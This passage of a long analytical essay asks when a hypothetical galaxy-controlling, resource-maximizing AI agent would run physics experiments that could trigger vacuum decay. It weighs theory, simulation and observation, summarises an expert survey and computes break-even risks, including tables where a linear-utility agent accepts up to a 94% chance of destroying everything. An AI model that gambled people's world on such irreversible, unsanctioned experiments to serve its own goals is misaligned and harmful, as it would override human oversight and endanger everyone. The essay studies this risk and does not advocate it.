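The machine might contain about as much matter as the fuel it uses. Two of Casher and Nussinov's pipes would contain about 40,000 solar masses, or one part in 1.5 million of the mass of the galaxy's stars, though the agent could take them apart afterwards and reuse the matter. Producing 1,000 events over a billion years would take the power output of a billion Suns, which a galactic agent could supply by feeding matter to black holes.

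The fuel for 1,000 events with accretion would make *c* in the break-even formula about 1/360,000 if the agent were always limited to the Milky Way's stars, and much less if it had reached other galaxies. If the experiment were safe and success would raise the agent's total by half, a 1 in 180,000 chance of success would be enough to justify using the fuel. Even if the experiment needed 100 times Lacki's minimum, a 1 in 1,800 chance would be enough.

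The resources these experiments require could therefore make a young AI postpone the most ambitious ones, but they would hardly stop an agent that controlled a galaxy. If the machine is physically possible, such an agent would leave it unbuilt only if the discovery were worth almost nothing to it or the experiment put too much of what it already has at risk.

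## How much could theory, simulation and observation reveal instead?

Before building a dangerous collider, an agent would want to know what it could learn without one. The easiest source to use is the data it already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest claim about how much such data could reveal. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits, and another picture follows every ten years. A world full of Einsteins works out much of the physics of the senders' universe from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

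He argues that people infer far less from data than is theoretically possible. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. An ideal reasoner would start with every set of laws a computer could simulate, give the shorter ones higher probabilities and discard those that didn't fit the data. If a law takes 8,000 bits to write down, its starting probability is around 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, so 8,000 perfectly informative bits could be enough to single it out, and one webcam frame contains millions of bits.

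Most of those bits are uninformative, according to a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, the next one adds almost nothing. The camera also can't detect the effects that would reveal a law of gravity. In Newton's theory any two objects attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple does. Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure such a force in the 1790s.

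Many other theories fit the frames too. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the post, of an apple and some grass, were generated by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

There are some good replies. Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration, while titotal asks whether the AI could know enough to use it. A law can also be short to state but hard to calculate with. Einstein's equations fit on one line for someone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces, so a superintelligence might not find them much more complicated than Newton's. And the apple itself is evidence, because many simple sets of laws wouldn't allow chemistry, life or cameras.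 (titotal's answer is that a simulated apple needs none of these.)

These replies help general relativity onto the list of candidates, but they don't help the AI choose it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | Einstein) / P(data | Newton).

Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by a billionth of a metre or less. A pixel covers perhaps a millimetre, so the last fraction is almost exactly 1, and the video leaves the odds almost unchanged however intelligent the AI is.

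As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would be limited to a few frames. It would have all published physics and the stored data from every collider, which might contain signals that people have missed. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

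He is less hopeful about particle physics. Physicists have invented many ingenious theories but "lack the data to choose between them", and he doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. His doubt is partly a guess, because nobody knows how much a superintelligence could extract from today's data, but there is also a mathematical reason for it.

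### Different laws, same predictions

Imagine two theories that each add one heavy particle to known physics. In theory A the particle has a mass of 10¹² eV and interacts with a strength, *g*, of 0.1. In theory B it has a mass of 10¹³ eV and a strength of 1. When ordinary particles exchange it, the size of the effect is proportional to

g² / (M² + p²),

where *M* is the particle's mass and *p* is the energy involved in the exchange. If *p* is small, this is almost exactly g²/M², which is the same in both theories.

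| Energy of the exchange (eV) | Effect in theory A, compared with g²/M² | Effect in theory B, compared with g²/M² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.999999 | 0.99999999 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 10¹² | 0.50 | 0.99 |

An agent whose experiments reached 10⁹ eV would have to measure the effect to about one part in a million to tell the theories apart. At 10¹² eV a rough measurement would be enough, and in theory A the agent could make the particle itself. Many other theories share the same low-energy value, including some with several new particles. The agent can write them all down and calculate what each predicts, but further reasoning won't tell them apart if their predictions agree to within its measurement errors.

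Precision can therefore substitute for energy, but each tenfold reduction in energy requires about a hundredfold improvement in accuracy. In *Quantum field theories with many fields*, Fraser-Taliente (2025) says this feature of effective field theories is why testing Planck-scale physics takes either a Planck-scale collider or the early universe.

The choice between the theories matters for engineering only if one of them predicts something useful that the agent could make only at high energies, such as a stable particle that destroys protons.

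### What consistency can rule out

Physicists can rule out many theories without an experiment, because most combinations of particles and forces are self-contradictory. According to the blog 4 gravitons, physicists know too little about nature's ultimate laws to predict much from them, but they can reasonably guess some features. For example, the laws should include quantum gravity and explain why particles have different masses.

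One requirement involves simple arithmetic. The Standard Model's particles come in three families, and the electric charges in each must add up to zero. In the lightest family, the electron has a charge of −1, the neutrino 0, the up quark +2/3 and the down quark −1/3. Each quark comes in three varieties, so the total is

−1 + 0 + 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.

If the total were anything else, the theory would give contradictory probabilities. So after physicists discovered the tau in 1975 and the bottom quark in 1977, they could be fairly confident that the bottom quark had a partner, the top quark, which experiments first detected in 1995.

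Gravity is a more impressive case. In the 1960s Steven Weinberg and others showed that if a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity, quantum mechanics and special relativity imply that gravity follows general relativity at low energies. An AI that already knew those two theories would have a short route to Einstein's equations, so Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for an AI with a physics library than for one with only a webcam.

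Consistency works best when combined with measurements. As Fraser-Taliente explains, once physicists know which particles exist, they can derive the form of the Standard Model's equations from a few general principles, but they still have to measure about 27 numbers. Those measurements can then yield predictions at higher energies. Fermi's theory of beta decay gave physicists only the ratio of the W particle's interaction strength to its mass. In the 1970s the theory that unified the weak and electromagnetic forces related that strength to the electron's charge and one other number, which experimenters measured by scattering neutrinos. This implied that the W's mass was close to 80 billion eV, which experiments confirmed in 1983.

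Mathematical consistency often shows that something must exist without showing what it is. Without the Higgs boson or a substitute, the calculated probabilities for collisions between W particles would exceed 100% at around 10¹² eV. So before physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, they knew it should find something, but not whether that would be one Higgs boson, several, or a new force.

The strongest case for pure theory is that there may be only one consistent theory of quantum gravity. Nobody has proved otherwise, and a superintelligence might find that theory. But one theory can still describe many possible universes. String theory, the most studied candidate, seems to have at least 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions with different particles and forces, and the agent would need measurements to work out which one describes its universe.

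Consistency arguments also assume principles such as the linearity of quantum mechanics and the speed limit on signals. The most valuable exploits would break those principles, so an agent can't use the arguments to rule out such exploits.

### What AI has achieved in physics

AI systems are now making original contributions to theoretical physics. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Many physicists had expected that this type of interaction would never occur. A second OpenAI model proved the formula, and the paper's human authors verified it.

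Larger results followed in October. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain computations must take, and solved problems in mathematics and physics. The physics results concern Yang–Mills theories, which 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces to a 1954 paper by Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills. The Standard Model consists largely of such theories. OpenAI's model rigorously proved that a quantum version exists in four dimensions, which nobody had done in 70 years.

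A computer could check the logic of this proof, but experts had to check that it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the original formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the object it described was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

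According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了* (2026), the rest of OpenAI's physics material extends further, to the full theory of the strong force and then to a grand unified theory that completes the Standard Model at very short distances. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* refers in its introduction to "completions" in the plural. The plural matters because a different completion could be just as consistent and predict different particles. An existence proof therefore establishes that the Standard Model can fit inside a larger consistent theory, but not that that theory describes nature.

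The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, illustrate the same distinction more clearly. In 2026 OpenAI showed that solutions to these equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. This settles a famous question about the equations, but it doesn't mean that water in a bucket could reach infinite speed. Water consists of molecules, and the equations stop describing it accurately long before that point.

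Mathematics suits AI because it needs no new data. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks such as checking proofs line by line, searching for counterexamples and proposing intermediate steps. A faster computer speeds up all of them. A claim about nature must also be checked against data, which may be much slower.

In November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with GPT-6 Astra, proposed a theory of quantum gravity for four-dimensional spacetime. 自由時報電子報's *挑戰物理學百年難題！史丹佛學者攜手GPT-6 Astra提出量子重力新理論* (2026) reports that the theory avoids some of the infinities that arise in earlier attempts and reproduces accepted results about black holes. Qué!'s *Un investigador de OpenAI dice haber unificado la física cuántica* (2026) describes a 54-page paper with a single author. Reproducing accepted results is a necessary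 test, but rival theories, including string theory, also reproduce some of them. To single out one theory, physicists need to find a measurement for which the theories predict different results.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes several attempts at such a test. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It couldn't develop the idea, and most of its answers merely imitated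 the language of old physics books.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model with a 1930 cutoff, and it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training data included later text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't work reliably.

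These failures are weak evidence about the most capable models. Talkie, one of the largest historical models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of text from before 1930. Leading models are far larger and were trained on far more text, but the test isn't fair for them because that text includes the answer. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, describes a test that avoids this problem by having a model design experiments with fictitious instruments to uncover rules that the testers invented.

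A study from Harvard and MIT is more worrying for AI physicists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains that researchers trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then examined whether it had learned the underlying law. 张 reports that it had instead produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. A model that predicts accurately within its training data may therefore be wrong about conditions it hasn't seen, and an agent planning a new kind of experiment would need accurate predictions about such conditions. But this model was small and specialized, and a superintelligence could test its own formulas on unfamiliar orbits.

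Even a perfect score on the Einstein test wouldn't make colliders unnecessary. In 1911 physicists already had the evidence for a new theory of gravity. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, experiments had shown that objects of different materials fall at the same rate, and special relativity was six years old. Today's physicists have some comparable clues, including dark matter and neutrino masses, but none that points clearly to what happens near the Planck energy.

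### What a simulation can show

An agent could simulate particle collisions instead of running them. A simulated collision can't start vacuum decay, and simulating one at the Planck energy doesn't use the energy in 70 Suns. But the programmer has to supply the physical laws. Smidt (2026) calls simulation "structured guesswork that explores what might happen under given laws". If the agent simulates a collision using a theory that predicts a new particle, it will find that particle whether or not it exists.

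Simulation is most useful when the agent knows the laws but can't solve the equations. The standard method for the strong force replaces continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of points. Each possible arrangement of the fields on the grid has a number called its action, *S*, and contributes with probability

e⁻ˢ / Z,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer samples arrangements at random according to these probabilities and averages the results. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used this method to calculate the proton's mass with an uncertainty of about 4%, and the answer agreed with the measured value.

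Lattice calculations can also show that an apparent discovery isn't one. Muons behave like tiny magnets, and in 2021 their measured magnetism differed from the standard prediction by 4.2 standard deviations, which many physicists took as a possible sign of new particles. Newer lattice calculations of the strong force's contribution raised the prediction. In 2025, the American laboratory Fermilab published its final measurement, which was accurate to 127 parts per billion and agreed with the revised prediction. An agent that had built a collider to look for those particles would have done so because of an error in its calculations.

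The lattice method treats time as if it were a fourth direction in space. In real time, the weights used for random sampling become complex numbers, which can't serve as probabilities, so the sampling fails. The same thing happens with very dense matter. Ordinary computers can therefore calculate a proton's mass but struggle to follow a collision moment by moment or describe the inside of a neutron star.

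A quantum computer could avoid this. In 2012 Stephen Jordan, Keith Lee and John Preskill published an algorithm for simulating collisions in a simple field theory.

1. The computer stores the value of the field at each point of a grid in quantum bits.
2. It prepares the empty-space state of a version of the theory without interactions, then adds particles moving towards each other.
3. It slowly turns on the interactions.
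4. It lets the particles collide, following the theory's own rules for how the field changes.
5. It slowly turns the interactions off again and measures which particles come out.

The number of steps a quantum computer needs to simulate a particle collision grows only as a power of the number of particles, their energy and the required accuracy. For strong interactions, the best known methods for ordinary computers take exponentially longer. A superintelligence with a large quantum computer could therefore predict what a collider would detect under each candidate theory, and build the one collider that would best distinguish them. It might also discover that known laws already allow something useful. But it would still need a real collision to learn which candidate is correct.

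Physicists have also built laboratory systems that follow equations similar to those for vacuum decay. In 2024 Alessandro Zenesini and colleagues reported an experiment with sodium atoms cooled to about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. They prepared the gas in a magnetic state that was stable against small disturbances but had more energy than another state. Bubbles of the lower-energy state appeared at random, and the average time before one formed changed with the experimental settings as the theory of vacuum decay predicts. In 2025 Jaka Vodeb and colleagues used a quantum computer with 5,564 quantum bits to watch such bubbles form and interact.

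These experiments are safe because the "vacuum" that decays is only the state of a small piece of matter. They test the mathematics physicists use to calculate how bubbles form. They can't measure the energy of empty space, so an agent would need other evidence to find out whether the real vacuum can decay.

### Cosmic rays and the early universe

High-energy collisions also happen naturally, and observing them adds no danger. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded a cosmic ray (a particle from space) with about 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV, as much energy as a baseball thrown at 95 kilometres an hour. When such a particle hits a stationary proton in the atmosphere, the energy available in the collision is only

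√(2 × 9.4 × 10⁸ × 3.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ eV,

where 9.4 × 10⁸ eV is the energy in a proton's mass. This is nearly 60 times what the Large Hadron Collider achieves, though less if the cosmic ray was an atomic nucleus, whose protons and neutrons share its energy.

But high-energy cosmic rays are rare. Fewer than one above 10²⁰ eV hits each square kilometre in a century. Even at energies that only match the Large Hadron Collider's collisions, a few million cosmic rays a year arrive over the 3,000 square kilometres of the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, while the collider produces about 10¹⁶ collisions a year. An agent that covered the entire Earth with detectors would still record about 10,000 times fewer collisions at that energy than the collider does.

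The collisions also happen high in the atmosphere, and detectors record only the shower of particles that reaches them. Physicists have used these showers to measure how often protons hit air nuclei at about 5.7 × 10¹³ eV. Cosmic rays can therefore reveal a dramatic change in how particles collide, but not the details of an uncommon process, and a rare new particle would probably go unnoticed.

The early universe reached much higher energies. Most cosmologists think it began with inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion that stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into the seeds of galaxies. In *Cosmological Collider Physics*, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Juan Maldacena (2015) explain how those fluctuations could contain a record of heavy particles. The expansion itself would have created particles with masses up to a few times *H*, the expansion rate expressed as an energy. These particles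 would have decayed quickly, but their presence would have slightly changed how large fluctuations relate to small ones.

If one fluctuation is *x* times as long as the others, a heavy particle adds a pattern proportional to

x^(−3/2) × cos(μ ln x + δ), with μ = √(m²/H² − 9/4),

where *m* is the particle's mass and δ is a constant. As *x* increases, the pattern swings up and down, and the speed of the swings gives the mass. The way the pattern depends on the angle between the fluctuations gives the particle's spin. Astronomers could therefore identify a new particle much as collider physicists do, about 13.8 billion years after it disappeared.

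Observations limit *H* to about 5 × 10²² eV, which is nearly four billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider but only about 1/240,000 of the Planck energy. The actual value could be much lower, and cosmologists haven't confirmed that inflation happened. The signal weakens quickly for heavier particles, roughly as e^(−πμ). It falls to about 1/3,500 for a particle of mass 3*H* and about 1/3,000,000 for one of mass 5*H*. Searches of galaxy maps and the cosmic background radiation have found no clear pattern so far.

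A resource maximizer could make far more measurements of the early universe. The background radiation provides around 10⁷ independent measurements of the early fluctuations. Radio waves from hydrogen that existed before the first stars could in principle provide around 10¹⁶, which would improve the accuracy by a factor of about 30,000. The maximizer could collect them with large radio telescopes on the far side of the Moon, where Earth's transmissions don't interfere. But it can observe only one early universe, so once it has measured all the available fluctuations, it can't repeat the experiment or change the settings.

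### Rare decays and precise measurements

Searching for proton decay is another safe way to probe physics at very high energies. In the unified theories that predict this decay, an extremely heavy particle makes it possible, and the proton's average lifetime grows as the fourth power of the particle's mass. Physicists can look for signs of the particle by watching an enormous number of protons for decays, without having to produce it.

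The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan contains 50,000 tonnes of water surrounded by light sensors. A decaying proton would produce a positron and a short-lived particle that turns into two gamma rays, and these would leave rings of light on the walls. The detector has found no convincing case of this decay, which implies that protons have an average lifetime of more than 2.4 × 10³⁴ years for this type of decay. In typical unified theories, the heavy particle that causes the decay must therefore have a mass above about 5 × 10²⁴ eV.

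Because of the fourth power, reaching ten times the mass requires 10,000 times as much water or time. This still takes far fewer resources than a collider. By the same rule, searching for a particle with the Planck mass would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ tonne-years, equivalent to watching a little over 1% of the water in the Earth's oceans for 1,000 years. The agent would have to find a way to exclude neutrinos, which can be mistaken for a decay and would be a much greater problem in such a large detector.

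A positive result would be a major discovery, but theories A and B would both remain possible in a new form. The lifetime depends on both the heavy particle's mass and how strongly it interacts, so measuring one lifetime can't determine both. Comparing different types of decay would reveal more about the interaction.

Neutrinos already provide a clue with the same ambiguity. Their masses are far smaller than those of other particles, and the simplest explanation involves a very heavy partner of mass *M*. The neutrino's mass would then be about

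y² × (1.7 × 10¹¹)² / M,

where *y* measures how strongly the two are linked. At least one kind of neutrino has a mass of 0.05 eV or more. If that is its mass and *y* is 1, *M* is about 6 × 10²³ eV, but if *y* is 0.001, *M* is only 6 × 10¹⁷ eV. Some explanations don't require a heavy partner at all.

Other precise measurements test for small effects that known physics forbids or makes extremely rare. In 2023 a group in Boulder, Colorado, used trapped, electrically charged molecules to test whether the electron's charge is slightly off-centre. The group found no sign that it is, which constrains many kinds of new particle with masses above 10¹³ eV. Measurements of kaons, which are particles that contain a strange quark, can be sensitive to new particles with masses around 10¹⁷ eV if those particles interact strongly and don't share the Standard Model's patterns.

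Kaons also provide one of the best examples of such an inference succeeding. Two types of kaon differ in mass by less than one part in 100 trillion. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used this difference to estimate the mass of the charm quark, which nobody had yet detected, at about 1.5 billion eV. Two teams found particles containing it a few months later, and the estimate was close. Gaillard and Lee could do this because they already had a specific theory of how strongly the charm quark interacts.

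Some effects become measurable because they accumulate. Certain ideas about quantum gravity predict that higher-energy photons travel slightly slower, with the slowing proportional to the photon's energy divided by the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of 3.1 × 10¹⁰ eV from an explosion more than seven billion light years away. The predicted delay was about 1.1 seconds, but the photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the explosion's first light. Observations of a brighter explosion in 2022 raised the minimum energy scale for such an effect to about ten times the Planck energy. Telescopes can test ideas about the Planck scale that predict an effect building up over billions of years, but most theories of quantum gravity don't predict one.

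### What only a collider could settle

Observation can reach higher energies than any collider an agent could build in the solar system, but it usually provides a single number or a pattern that the agent can't reproduce. In a collider, the agent chooses the particles and their energy, repeats the collision as many times as its resources allow, and measures a new particle's mass, lifetime and interactions separately. It needs those details to judge whether the particle is useful.

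A technology may also depend directly on high-energy collisions. If the agent wants to manufacture a particle that doesn't exist in nature, it will eventually have to run the process, however good its theory is. Safe research beforehand can make a disaster less likely, but the first attempt will still be an experiment, with whatever danger the theory has failed to predict.

| Method | Highest energy it can test (eV) | What it can settle | What would still need a collider |
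|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and existing data | No fixed limit | Which theories contradict themselves or past measurements | Choosing between consistent theories that differ only in high-energy collisions |
| Simulation | No fixed limit | What a given theory predicts, and what known laws allow | Whether the theory's predictions for such collisions are true |
| Laboratory analogues | None directly | Whether the mathematics of bubble formation works | How real particles behave at high energies |
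| Cosmic rays | About 10¹⁵ | Large changes in common types of collision | Rare processes and the properties of short-lived particles |
| Relics of the early universe | About 10²³, if inflation happened at the highest energy allowed | The mass and spin of some heavy particles | Making those particles and measuring how they interact |
| Proton decay | About 5 × 10²⁴ so far | Whether protons decay, and into what | The heavy particle's mass and interaction strength separately |
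| Precise measurements of electrons and kaons | About 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Whether something unknown is affecting familiar particles | What that unknown thing is, in most cases |
| Timing light from distant explosions | About 10²⁹, for one type of effect | Whether a photon's speed depends on its energy | Almost everything else about collisions near the Planck energy |

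## When would the AI run an experiment that might destroy everything?

After the agent has learned all it can from theory, simulation and observation, it still has to decide whether to run a collision that might be fatal. Vacuum decay is the hardest case, because it would destroy every backup it could reach. Physicists don't know whether vacuum decay can happen or, if it can, whether a machine could start it.

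### Could a machine start vacuum decay?

The Higgs field gives the Standard Model's particles their masses, and it has the same value throughout empty space, about 2.5 × 10¹¹ eV. If the Standard Model's equations hold far beyond the energies physicists have tested, the field would have less energy at values above roughly 10²⁰ eV than at its present value. Our vacuum would then be metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but isn't the lowest-energy state.

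Decay begins with a bubble of the lower-energy state. Making a bubble of radius *b* takes an energy of approximately

E = 4πσb² − (4/3)πεb³,

where σ is the energy in each unit of the bubble's surface and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases by changing state. The surface matters more when the bubble is small, so a bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε shrinks and disappears, while a larger one grows. Bubbles in a fizzy drink follow the same rule.

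According to the blog post *Destroying the universe*, a large enough bubble would need less than a kilojoule, about the energy it takes to lift 100 kilograms by one metre. Arranging that energy is difficult because a machine would have to create many Higgs bosons at once, all moving inwards as one coordinated wave, and each boson lasts only about 10⁻²² seconds. Colliding two particles is exponentially unlikely to produce such a wave, and intense heat doesn't help much either. Dense matter makes the vacuum more stable, because particles become heavier as the Higgs field increases.

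Tiny black holes might trigger vacuum decay more easily, but experts disagree about this. The post's author thinks there is about a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could start vacuum decay. This combines a 10% chance of doing it through the Higgs field with a 16% chance of exploiting some instability in quantum gravity.

Higher energy alone doesn't make a collider dangerous. Cosmic rays have probably collided somewhere in our past at energies close to those where the Higgs field may become unstable, and the universe survived. But natural collisions provide no such evidence of safety for Planck-energy collisions, or for machines that bring many particles together in a precise pattern.

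### What physicists think

In October 2025, Stone, Saleh and colleagues published *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, which they believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. They contacted 105 researchers and received 20 replies, mostly from people who had published on vacuum decay. They asked how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger decay, on purpose or by accident.

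| Probability given | Is the vacuum metastable? | If so, could technology trigger decay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | 7 people | 12 people, of whom 11 said 0% |
| 50% | 6 people | 1 person |
| 70% to 100% | 7 people | 5 people, all at 90% or more |
| Not described | None | 2 people |
| Reported average | 45.6% | 18.8% |

The second average doesn't fit the replies. Five replies of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% would make the average of 20 replies at least 25.5%, even if everyone else said 0%. The split between the replies is more informative than either average.

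Four of the people who answered 0% argued that if decay could be triggered, it would already have happened, in the hot early universe or in the billions of years since. Others thought the energy required was too high, or that an experiment could affect the field only locally. Those who answered 90% or more reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested accelerators as large as the Sun, Planck-energy accelerators and artificial black holes.

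The argument from history is strong against ordinary collisions and heat, but weaker against a precise arrangement that nature never produces. The opposing argument is also too hasty, because the laws of physics can allow a process that requires more control than any physical machine could have. Stone and colleagues also suspect that some respondents gave low answers, probably unconsciously, to avoid alarming people about present-day colliders. Some physicists who declined to take part cited that worry.

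### Why these are not the risks of a single experiment

Multiplying the two reported averages gives about an 8.6% chance that some possible technology could trigger vacuum decay. The risk of a particular collider is

r = P(decay can be triggered) × P(this collider triggers it, if it can be triggered).

The survey addresses only the first factor. A civilization with unlimited technology might manage to destroy everything after millions of years of trying, but a physicist looking for a new particle would have almost no chance of doing so by accident. The second factor could be one in a billion, or close to 1 for a machine that makes the wrong kind of black hole.

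The averages mostly reflect disagreement about a fixed fact, whether the laws of nature allow machines to start vacuum decay, rather than the chance of a random event each time a collider runs. If the laws don't allow it, the agent can run the experiment as often as it likes. If a certain collision always starts vacuum decay, the first one is fatal. An agent that is 99.9% sure such a collision is harmless therefore faces a total risk of 0.1%, however many times it plans to repeat the collision. If each collision instead had an independent 0.1% chance of starting decay, the agent would have about an even chance of surviving 693 of them.

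### How much risk would each agent accept?

The break-even formula works with any value of *r*, so the agent can calculate the most risk it would accept before it knows how risky the experiment is. The table below uses the same experiment as before, which has a 1% chance of a usable discovery and takes 0.1% of everything the agent would otherwise get. The bounded agents use the earlier utility function, x / (x + s).

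| Gain factor | Linear utility | Bounded, halfway to its maximum | Bounded, 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.15% | 0.0023% |
| 1.4 (complete conversion instead of accretion) | 1.3% | 0.36% | 0.0048% |
| 15 (converting dark matter as well) | 13% | 0.83% | 0.0084% |
| 139 (complete conversion instead of fusion) | 58% | 0.93% | 0.0089% |
| Unlimited | Almost 100% | 0.94% | 0.0090% |

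The linear agent's risk limit keeps rising as the discovery gets larger, while the bounded agents' limits soon level off. An agent that is 99.9999% of the way to its maximum, like Bostrom's with its 32 paperclips, would accept a risk of only about 1 in 110 million, even for unlimited resources.

These figures assume that the discovery is unlikely. For a guaranteed benefit, a summary of a talk by Jones from Markus Academy (2023) gives a simpler rule. The highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the two utilities:

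r* = 1 − u(without) / u(with).

If the agent were certain to discover how to convert both ordinary and dark matter, its total would be 16 times as large. A linear agent would accept up to a 94% chance of destroying everything to make that discovery. The bounded agent that is halfway to its maximum would accept up to 47%, and the one that is 99% of the way there would accept up to 0.9%.

Suppose the agent takes the survey's 8.6% as the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at all. With a gain factor of 0.5, the linear agent would run the collider if it put the chance of triggering decay, assuming decay can be triggered, below about 4.6%. The agent that is 99% satisfied would require a chance below about 1 in 3,700. With a gain factor of 15, the linear agent would build a machine that was certain to start vacuum decay if any machine could, because its limit of 13% is higher than 8.6%. The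 limit is also higher than the 11.6% that results from correcting the second average to 25.5%. The agent would refuse to build that machine only if its estimate were closer to the 25% in *Destroying the universe*.

These results depend heavily on estimates that nobody can make well. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that raises people's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years, which produces the one-in-three risk mentioned earlier. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the best policy is never to use it.

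The agent must also allow for mistakes in its safety calculations. Suppose its theory implies that a collision is perfectly safe, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the collision has a 10% chance of being fatal. The overall risk is then one in 10 million. A linear agent can ignore this risk, but it is about 11 times the limit for the agent with the paperclips.

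Greater intelligence would reduce such errors but not eliminate them. A simple theory might explain everything that happens in stars, supernovae and existing colliders but fail to predict vacuum decay in an artificial arrangement of particles, so an agent that preferred this theory for its simplicity would have no warning.

### How long should the agent wait?

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Should We Ban Physics?* asked whether an intelligent species would survive longer if it postponed all new kinds of physics experiment until it could think without making errors. One reader replied that most science could wait a couple of thousand years while people did safer and more useful things first, but a patient resource maximizer would be willing to wait much longer.

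The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that about three are lost each year, or one part in 5 billion of those now within reach. Postponing a launch by a year is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

Postponing a physics experiment should lose the agent even less, because it can send out its probes in the meantime. It loses only the benefit of the discovery in galaxies that the news can no longer reach. If an experiment has an expected gain of 0.5% and a 1-in-1,000 risk of total loss, delaying it by a year reduces its expected value by less than a trillionth of R, ignoring the resources the collider uses, so almost any improvement in safety would justify the delay.

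The table compares running this experiment now with waiting until safe research has removed the whole risk. The shares of galaxies lost are Ord's.

| Delay | Galaxies lost | Expected gain from the experiment, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the risk still present | None | 0.40% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.50% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 0.49% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 0.40% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 0.10% |

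A patient agent would wait up to about a billion years to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk. It would wait longer if the danger were greater, and give up sooner if the research had stopped making progress. The calculation assumes that the agent can save its fuel while it waits.

Waiting also puts some galaxies out of danger. Light from an experiment run 10 billion years from now could reach only about 20% of the galaxies that light sent today can reach. A bubble of vacuum decay travels no faster than light, so the other 80% would be safe from it. If fast probes had already settled those galaxies, the AI would no longer lose everything to vacuum decay at home. *Destroying the universe* similarly finds that the galaxies most likely to survive are those at the frontier of a civilization's expansion.

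This doesn't make the experiment more attractive to a linear agent. News of a discovery can't travel faster than light either, so galaxies beyond the bubble's reach can't benefit from the discovery. The possible gain and loss shrink by the same proportion, so the break-even risk stays the same, apart from the effect of the resources used by the collider.

An agent close to its goal reacts very differently. Suppose it is 99% of the way to its maximum utility and 80% of its resources are out of the bubble's reach. Those resources alone would give it nearly all its current utility, so it has little to lose. Ignoring the resources the collider uses, its break-even risk for a gain factor of 0.5 rises from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 275, not far below the linear agent's 1 in 200. Expanding first makes the agent safer, but it also removes most of its reason to protect the resources the bubble could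 still reach.

### Learning where the danger lies

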